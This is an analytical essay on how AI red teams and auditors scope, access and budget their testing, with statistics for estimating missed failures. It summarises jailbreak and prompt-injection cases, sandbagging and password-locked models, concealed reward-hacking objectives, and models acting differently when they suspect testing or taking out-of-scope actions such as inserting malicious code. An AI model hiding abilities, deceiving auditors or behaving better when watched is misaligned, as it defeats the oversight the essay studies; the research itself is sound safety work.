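*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six published exercises on early systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones, such as assessing risks to national security. Developers hoped that a broad aim would produce varied findings, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever risk was easiest to trigger. Six exercises chosen from public reports can't show how common this was, but they do show that a risk can be in scope without anyone testing for it.

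A later review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), examined the instructions for 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions were only to make the AI behave badly, while others specified one risk and divided it into subcategories. Some did not define a harmful reply. Two teams could therefore test the same model for what they both call the same harm while following instructions that have almost nothing in common.

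**Contested harms.** In 2024, Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by type of risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how much it matters, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if nearly everyone would agree, as with leaked private data. They found 69 papers on dissentive risks alone, 19 on consentive risks alone, 14 on both and two on neither. They concluded that researchers had put undue effort into dissentive risks, but the count doesn't establish this. Contested harms may need more papers because they are harder to define. The sorting is also debatable, since they classed instructions for building a bomb as dissentive.

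**Single replies.** Of the 22 people in the interview study, 19 tested only single turns, meaning one prompt and one reply. One of the other three described a model that refused a direct request for bomb-making instructions but gave them during a longer conversation that hid the purpose. No review counted tests for slow harms to users, but single-turn tests can hardly detect them. An overly agreeable chatbot, as GPT-4o became after an update in 2025, may do harm over weeks without any single reply looking alarming. Failures found deep in a conversation may also get less attention. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, because typical users don't behave that way. Some users, such as lonely teenagers, might still have conversations that long in a single day.

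Single-reply testing also ends too early. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone checks whether a person could use it or could have found it by searching the web. The paper offers this as an interpretation of current practice and doesn't count how many exercises end this way. If it is right, red teams may overstate some risks and miss others.

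**The model and the product.** *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Sorting papers into two fields would produce some of this split, and a paper can leave out work that a team did. Still, the gap is large, and it agrees with CSET's finding that most exercises test the model in isolation.

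One of Microsoft's operations illustrates what such tests can miss. The team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the AI write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data. The model's part might have looked harmless, since it was meant to write scripts. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) go further and want red teams to question a system from its conception to its retirement, including whether the problem needs AI at all. Their paper makes an argument and proposes a framework, so it supports the idea that testers neglect the wider system but doesn't show how much they neglect it.

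**Languages.** The claim that most testing is in English is plausible, but these reviews didn't measure it. Majumdar and colleagues and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues both repeat it from earlier work. The interviews show why it would matter. One participant asked a chatbot whether using a phone for a long time would harm the eyes. It replied sarcastically in English that going blind now would save trouble later, but in Chinese it told the user not to worry and to carry on. Testing only in English would find the cruelty but miss the bad advice. Another participant got past safeguards by mixing several languages in one sentence.

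Translating an English list would not be enough either. The safety company ActiveFence, which Ofcom cites as a good example, had specialists write over 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Its Bengali hate-speech prompts used phrases from a particular nationalist movement, which a translator working from English would have had no reason to include.

Some practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* worried that testers concentrate on attacks and neglect normal use. One auditor said that testers try as many things as they can but don't perform daily activities. If nobody uses a model to make pictures of nurses, a bias in those pictures matters less than one that affects thousands of people a day. An attack success rate doesn't capture this difference, because it depends on which prompts the testers chose, not on how often people would type them.

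### Narrow threat models and public definitions of harm

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams should define a threat model "with as much specificity as possible" and follow it closely. Because red teaming is expensive and the possible risks are almost endless, they want testers to imitate a realistic attacker and concentrate on the weaknesses that attacker would probably use. The host organisation and the testers would agree on goals and limits beforehand, as they do in cybersecurity, and could then hold each other to them. But they also want teams to attack the whole system, and they accept speculative threat models in research. They recommend consulting psychologists when the scope includes psychological harm.

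If only the developer defines harm, it decides what counts as a failure for everyone else. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that public red-teaming events don't solve this, because they usually invite people to test a finished system and give them no part in shaping it. It calls for people's everyday experience of harm to influence development much earlier. Such experience seems to be scarce in research as well, since none of the 22 interviewees in the 2026 study had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming specifically.

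Public red teaming can still use a fixed list of risks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the main aim of red teaming as covering a system's entire "harm surface", and testers commonly organise that search with a ready-made taxonomy of risks. A thousand volunteers could work through an official list without adding to it, while a small closed team could work without a list.

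Ofcom's fictional chatbot is a good test of both positions. Suppose it has three faults. It produces distressing images when a child frames the request as role play, it doesn't recognise a new code word for extreme fasting, and it praises a child for self-discipline each time the child mentions skipping a meal. The praise is so mild that nobody reading one conversation would be alarmed.

A team with a narrow threat model might imitate a child with an eating disorder who seeks harmful content in a single session. The team would very likely find the images, measure how often they appear, and rerun the same prompts after a fix. It would find the code word only if its specialist already knew it. It would miss the praise, because a child receives that when just talking about the day rather than looking for forbidden content.

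Suppose the service asks people who have recovered from eating disorders, and some parents, to help define the harm. They would be more likely to know the code word, and someone might well remember how dangerous praise can be, but they might never think of the role-play trick. They might also disagree about whether the chatbot should ever mention calories, because some would find this dangerous but a child with diabetes might need the information. The service would have to settle this, and a list that included everyone's concerns could leave testers too little time for any of them.

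The example suggests that the two positions are more compatible than they first seem. Once someone has thought of the praise, a team can write a very specific threat model for it: a child who is not seeking harm, a month of conversations, and a chatbot that remembers them. The narrow team misses the fault because nobody who helped write the threat model had thought of it, not because the model is specific. The two positions do conflict over what testers should do when they notice something outside the threat model halfway through. Testers who follow the model closely note the surprise and move on, while testers with an open scope can pursue it.

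A 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues offers some evidence on how specific the instructions should be. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker produced 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models. Another model judged the replies, 20,812 of which were usable. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

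| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical harm | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological harm | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

Broad instructions did slightly better overall, but the most specific ones did best for psychological harm. These results only weakly support either side, because the experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many different failures they uncovered. Also, an attacker told to look for physical harm in general can pick something easier than ricin. On one heavily guarded model, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with the specific ones. This could mean that broad instructions are better at finding weaknesses, or just that the model has stronger safeguards against ricin requests than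 against milder ones. The attackers were also AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently.

In the same study, attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not, which complicates Ofcom's recommendation that testers clearly define the harm they are looking for. The study used only five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between them could explain the gap. A definition is most useful for deciding whether a reply was harmful, so a team could give it to the people who judge the replies and leave it out of the attackers' instructions.

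### Reserving time for unlisted risks

A mixed design spends most of the engagement on an agreed list and keeps some time for anything else. Ofcom describes targeted and open-ended evaluations as alternatives, but a team could easily do both. The time for open-ended testing might come from the 143 person-days in Ofcom's cost estimate for the chatbot exercise, of which 55 go on running the tests. The specialist in eating disorders, who is the person most likely to recognise an unexpected harm, has 33 days for planning, analysis and writing, but none while the tests are running.

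Suppose the service reserves a fifth of the testing time, or 11 person-days, and leaves 44 for the list. It also pays for five more days of the specialist's time and invites a few people who have recovered from eating disorders. During the reserved days, they can talk to the chatbot about anything, for as long as they like, and record whatever worries them, even if it fits no category. To look for harms that develop slowly, they could write a month of diary-like messages and send them in one afternoon, if the chatbot's memory treats the messages as coming from separate days.

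The reserved days should come first, so that a discovery such as the praise for skipped meals can be added to the list and the rest of the team can test it thoroughly. Some developers in the 2024 review similarly used early rounds of testing to choose priorities for later ones. If the open-ended work came last, a late start or an approaching release date could easily leave no time for it. Reserving these days leaves a fifth less time for the listed risks, which seems acceptable when many of the 10,000 prompts are variations on one another.

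The team would still have to decide how to categorize its findings. One participant in the interview study fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another collected real conversations and then grouped the problems into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that researchers using fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, and that categories made afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement. In a mixed design, two people could separately sort the findings outside the fixed categories and discuss any disagreements. The report should keep these findings apart from the attack success rate, because a few discoveries in free conversation are weak evidence of how often a failure occurs.

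The right size for the reserve is unknown, and a fifth is only a guess. A team may need less for a familiar product it has already tested four times, and much more for a new kind of product. Some risks will remain untested whatever the reserve's size. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues recommended that reports name the significant risks that testers knowingly left out. The chatbot's owner could write that the team had tested for eating-disorder content with several thousand prompts, had spent 11 days looking for anything else, and had not tested in any language other than English.

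## Experiments that vary the testers' access

Testers can look for the right failure and still miss it because their access is too limited to find it. In early 2024, outside testers of the leading commercial models could usually do little more than send prompts and read replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more access than this.

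### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible prompts to search, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only a strange prompt triggers. With white-box access, testers can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also alter the model's activations, study what it represents internally, or train it a little further to see whether suppressed abilities come back, though Charnock and colleagues would class some of that further training as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the documentation, code, training data and internal test results that show how the developer built the system.

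Google took a different view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position in between. It argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because the system's replies show how it would behave in practice, and considers in which contexts they need more.

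Casper and colleagues mostly show that deeper access makes more techniques possible, but those techniques may not find anything new. Testing whether they do takes experiments. A fair test would give several equally skilled teams the same time, money and models with known flaws, and vary only their access. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, so that a team can't succeed by suspecting every model. The flaws should also be too well hidden for a few ordinary questions to reveal. No study meets all these conditions, but several meet some of them by using "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw.

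### Hidden abilities and further training

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hide a known ability in a model. The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not, so a tester without the password would see only the weak answers. They then trained the locked models further, without the password, to see how much of the hidden ability returned.

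Very little training was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example could be enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one group of problems also unlocked other groups, and sometimes abilities behind a different password. However, the method worked less well when the examples were often wrong, no matter how many there were. It also fell short on one task, explaining the mistakes in code, probably because the model could not learn to imitate the examples well.

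In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with deeper access. They used eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, to make 64 versions of a small open model forget biology that could help someone cause harm. They added one model from earlier work and tried 11 attacks on each of the 65. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by changing its activations or its weights (the numbers it learns in training).

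The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. One of the most successful unlearning methods lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised that to only 28%, so a black-box tester would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score from 26% to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tried a private prompt attack that their co-authors had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. All the models were derived from the same small model, so the figures might differ for larger ones.

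Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is not always clear whether further training reveals an ability or teaches it again. The fine-tuning data here included biology papers, so some of the gain could be new learning. But for six of the eight unlearning methods, one training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, which seems too fast for the model to have learned the subject from scratch.

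How much this matters depends on who might attack the model. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the 66% is a realistic measure of the risk. If the public can only send prompts, it is a cautious estimate that may be much too high. Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 openly, but Che and colleagues observe that its accounts of red teaming them do not mention tampering attacks. The tests therefore seem to have left out attacks that any user of the models could carry out. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks and defences in one toolkit, which makes them easier to include in a scope.

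### Blind auditing games

In an auditing game, testers examine a model without knowing what the organisers have done to it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Three of the four blind teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

Four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. A team that fails may have had the wrong tools, less experience or a bad first idea. Even if the losing team also had the least access, that would happen by chance one time in four. Repeating the game with the access levels swapped would help, but the organisers would need new models or new people, because a team that already knows the answer cannot play again.

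*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models with no planted flaw. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, usually by doing badly on purpose. One team built five models, and another team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging. The builders had password-locked two, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model. The other three were not sandbagging, but the builders gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion and padded the third to look larger than it was.

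The testers first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and read activations. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the builders had made | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
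| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Sound; a padded copy of a small model | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The testers judged one of the five models correctly at first and two later, while tossing a coin for each would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. They distrusted Yew because it seemed weak for its size, although it was a copy of the model they were using as a trusted reference.

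The testers' access to Cedar's activations gave them evidence of its flaw, but they did not recognise it as such. They looked for deception using probes, simple classifiers that read activations, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, so the testers did not trust them enough to act on the result.

The testers changed their minds about Cedar when training it on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply. The same technique would probably have exposed Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the hacking tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the testers ran out of time and trained Oak only on other tasks, where it had little hidden ability. They saw no improvement on the hacking tasks and became less suspicious, so their judgment of Oak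 was less accurate than before they had training access.

This training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, in one case by ten points, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less if the aim is to learn what a model can do. Because the training worked on both Cedar and Oak, Taylor and colleagues recommend using it to remove possible sandbagging without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

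The game does not isolate the effect of access, because the testers had studied the models for 160 hours before they could train them. Its outcome also depended on how well the builders hid the flaws. In an easier trial game, the testers used only black-box methods, caught one of the two sandbagging models and did not flag any sound model by mistake.

### Where black-box methods did as well or better

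Access to internals has been less useful for finding secrets and habits. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny having it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and a smaller model acting as the auditor tried to guess it.

When the auditor asked directly, the best methods were black-box ones, which involved writing the first words of the model's answer for it or getting it to write the user's side of the conversation. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse for the secret word. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

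These methods count as black-box because they involve only text, but testers cannot write the start of the model's answer in an ordinary chat window. A scope that specifies "black-box access" may therefore rule out the black-box methods that worked best.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on more models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

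With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

A tool could find good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one white-box tool picked up signs of competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent's overall success rate with that tool was only 22.3%.

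Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are more capable, so a stronger investigator might use the same evidence better. The experiment also added one tool at a time, but a real tester with white-box access could use all the black-box methods too.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a mathematical account of when internals can help. Suppose a tester is trying to predict a model's yes-or-no decision Y on a new case X. The tester has some past decisions D and the model's own explanation V, and might also get the output W of a white-box tool. If A is the highest accuracy anyone could reach with the given information, then

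0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much information W adds about the decision beyond what the tester could already work out. The gain cannot be negative for an ideal tester, who can ignore a useless tool, and it is small if the tool mostly repeats what the model's answers already show. If I is 0.005 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most five percentage points. The agent in *AuditBench* did worse with some tools, so it was not an ideal tester, and human testers may not be either.

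To measure the gain, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and then predicted others. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

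| The model's explanations | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

When the model's explanation of its decision was true, questioning the model worked at least as well as examining its internals. When the explanation was false, questioning made the predictions slightly worse, while the best white-box tool, which traced the facts that influenced the decision, improved them by nearly four points. Several other well-known tools gave no reliable benefit, mainly because they identified the facts in the model's input without showing which ones affected its decision.

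The way researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models whose medical answers had a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age. Black-box auditing did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a different method, one white-box tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

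Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier draft, where their training left such obvious traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed that advantage. Flaws that arise by accident in a commercial model may be harder to detect from activations than the secret word was in either version.

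So far, the experimental evidence for deeper access is strongest for finding hidden abilities, because further training can recover abilities that prompting does not. For secrets and hidden habits, inventive prompting has usually found more than tools that read a model's internals. Prompting's advantage shrinks or disappears when the model's account of itself is missing or false, which is the case that worries auditors most.

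### What each kind of access adds

Reasoning traces can help testers tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. If a model writes that it should fail a test to avoid restrictions, testers can see that the failure is deliberate without using a probe. But traces help only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without working out a plan, so their traces contained no plan.

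Giving testers a helpful-only version of a model, which is trained not to refuse harmful requests, deals with open refusals but does not rule out sandbagging, where the model hides its abilities. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests, and refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not return. Earlier studies had more success at recovering hidden abilities, often with training data closer to the tests.

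Training data can reveal the source of a failure, sometimes before anyone has triggered it. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used datasets. Knowing how a developer collected its data can also suggest what to test. If the people who wrote the training examples were not representative of the public, the model may have learned their biases. Taylor, Sheshadri, Zhong and their respective colleagues all withheld the training data from their testers, so their experiments do not show how much it would have helped.

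Access to a model's activations could give testers evidence that a failure is absent, which black-box testing cannot do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Prompting can only produce examples of the model adapting its answers or not. But if a classifier cannot tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably is not using that information. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, since a better one might find the difference.

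Fine-tuning has the best experimental record of these kinds of access, but it usually requires good examples of the behaviour testers want to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such examples may not exist when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing them. If testers can still judge which answers are good, they can reward those instead, and this often worked on the password-locked models. A scheming model might defeat either method by performing well whenever it seemed to be in training and deliberately underperforming at other times.

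### Evaluation awareness

In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*, written with the auditing institute AVERI, argued that evaluation awareness has made black-box tests unreliable for judging whether people could lose control of an AI system. The reasoning of several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, has included speculation that they were being tested.

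The best evidence that testers' access matters comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. They edited the model's reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages in a related test lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers could not have run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, because they had to change the reasoning and not just read it.

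Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases where the model had not mentioned it. The model mentioned it in only 0.8% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

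Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, activations and model versions with fewer safeguards. It says outside evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators do not need it. For example, if a developer suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

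Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since its business is testing models and it has wanted this kind of access for years. It helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues, and its short summary of that paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), already argued that rigorous evaluations should include white-box techniques. This interest doesn't weaken the o3 result, which shows that awareness can change behaviour substantially, at least in one model, and that a test which ignores awareness can understate the risk.

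The evidence that white-box tools can solve the problem is weaker. Nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview, so we can't check whether 6.5% is too high or too low. The probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, and the honesty tool in *AuditBench* produced false confessions. Suppressing a signal inside a model could change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Apollo writes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but Apollo's figures do not show that it is true.

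The demand that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer is easier to defend, because it does not depend on the tools working well. If a developer reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made little difference, an outside evaluator needs the same controls to check whether the developer suppressed the right signal.

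## Time and effort: the mathematics of search and experiments with larger budgets

Even with the right access, testers can run out of time, as they did with Oak in the sandbagging game. Access makes it possible to find a failure, and the budget determines how many attempts they can make.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice in a fraction p of conversations about medicines, and testers hold n such conversations, each independent of the others. One conversation passes without the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the testers see the failure at least once is therefore

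P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chances are as follows.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A thousand conversations sounds thorough, but about nine teams in ten that held them would have nothing to report.

A short test can also miss more common failures. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs of its cyber evaluations on seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions, spread over ten runs. At that rate, about 8% of runs, a team that made only five runs would see no such action about 65% of the time. In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. If that happens once in 122 runs on average, a team repeating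 all 122 runs would miss it 37% of the time. These figures are rough because the models probably differed and one incident is a weak basis for a rate.

### What a clean result rules out

Testers who find nothing can use the same formula to work out how common the failure could still be. They look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tries without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

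After 30,000 clean tries, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A product with a billion uses could still fail 100,000 times, though the true number may be zero. That many failures might be tolerable if each is a clumsy apology, but not if each deletes a customer's files. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tries.

The rule also requires independent tries that resemble real use. Suppose the testers write 100 prompts and run each one 300 times, and the failure occurs every time with one prompt in 10,000 and never with the rest. Their 30,000 tries have about a 1% chance of finding the failure, the same as if they had run each prompt once. Repetition helps find failures that occur only some of the times a prompt is run, but not failures that occur only with kinds of prompts the testers didn't write.

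Human testers can rarely repeat a test many times. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that expert red teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once. If a failure occurs in a fifth of attempts, a single try has an 80% chance of missing it. At the time, AISI started with automated tests lasting a few days and moved to slower work, up to several weeks of expert red teaming, if the early results were worrying. This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but a false negative in the automated tests could end the search. AISI listed the reliability of these quick tests as an open question.

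### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams that test the same system separately can estimate how many failures both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later checks what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 failures, team B finds 15, and five are on both lists. A third of B's failures were already on A's list. If B's list is a fair sample of all the failures, then A found about a third of them all, and the total is about 60:

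N ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Between them the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different failures, so about 30 remain.

When the overlap is small, a difference of one failure changes the estimate considerably. Four failures in common would have put the total at 75, and six would have put it at 50. The estimate also assumes that the two teams' findings are independent. If some failures are easy to find and both teams find those first, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one team consists of chemists and the other of hackers, because they will find fewer of the same failures.

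The estimate leaves out failures that are outside both teams' scopes. Suppose the system has another 40 failures in its voice mode, which neither team may test. Team A still finds 20 failures, team B still finds 15, and they still have five in common, so the estimate stays at 60 when the true total is 100. If A finds a share a of the N failures that both teams can reach, and B independently finds a share b, the expected counts are aN for A, bN for B and abN for the overlap. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives N, which excludes the voice failures, however many there are.

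Another error arises when the teams' scopes only partly overlap. If only team A had access to an email inbox, and six of its 20 failures came from there, team B could not have found those six. The teams should leave them out, which gives an estimate of 14 × 15 / 5 = 42 failures in the area they shared. The inbox contains those six and an unknown number of failures that team A didn't find.

### Testing as species discovery

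A single team can make a similar estimate from its own records. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme applied it to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. Each distinct path an input takes through the code counts as a species.

Most of the information about missing species is in the rarest ones that turned up. If the ecologists caught nearly every species dozens of times, there are probably few left to find. If they caught many species only once, there are probably many others that they happened to catch zero times. Let S be the number of species seen in n inputs, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Then, for large n,

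chance that the next input is a new species ≈ f₁ / n

total number of species ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

The first formula is the Good-Turing estimate and the second is Chao1. Böhme tried them on a week-long run against libjpeg-turbo, software that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million, and the estimated total was about 6,370 paths, so the fuzzer had found about 78% of them. After 24 hours that share was 98%. Six more days raised it only to 99.7%, and the program never crashed.

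Böhme presents this as a way to decide when to stop, and it is clearly better than stopping when the testers lose interest. But the estimated total at the end of the first day was too low. It had fallen to about 5,200 paths, and by the end of the week the fuzzer, AFL, had found 5,392. Böhme also notes that the estimates apply "only over AFL's search space". They leave out paths that AFL could never reach, just as the two teams' estimate leaves out the voice failures.

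A red team could use the same formulas. Suppose it holds 2,000 conversations with a chatbot and records 12 kinds of failure, six of them seen once and two seen twice. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%, and there are probably about 12 + 36 / 4 = 21 kinds in all. If the product has a million similar conversations a day, about 3,000 of them would show a kind of failure that is not in the report. The result depends on how the team sorts its findings, because splitting one kind of failure into five rare ones gives a much higher estimate.

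Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how the number of bugs found grows with the budget, using nearly 300 programs and over four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. In one set of programs, one machine took almost six hours to find vulnerabilities that 512 machines would find in under a minute. But each additional new bug found in the same period may require doubling the number of machines. Böhme and Falk calculated the results for larger fleets by rescaling the times in recorded runs and assumed that the machines lose no time coordinating, so real fleets would need more machines or more time.

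The pattern follows from adding up the chance of finding each failure:

expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

If a system has failures with rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, testers will find an average of 2.7 of them in a thousand tries, 3.7 in ten thousand and 4.7 in a hundred thousand. Each extra failure takes ten times as many tries as the one before. A developer who extends an engagement from one week to two should therefore not expect twice as many findings if the testers keep working the same way.

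The time and effort needed to find an attack also protect the system, because an attacker searching in the same way has to spend them too. This protection disappears when someone publishes a working attack that the developer hasn't blocked, because repeating a known attack takes little effort.

### Attackers who learn

The formulas so far treat the tries as random draws from a fixed pool. Attackers who learn from each attempt can succeed in far fewer tries. A lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are enough to open it. Models often give attackers a similar signal, such as a partial answer or a less firm refusal, which shows that the last change to the prompt helped.

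If the chance of success is p₁ on the first try, p₂ on the second and so on, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An attacker whose chance of success on each try starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 1% of its current value with every try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within about 570 tries. If the chance stayed at 1 in 10,000, the attacker would need about 30,000 tries.

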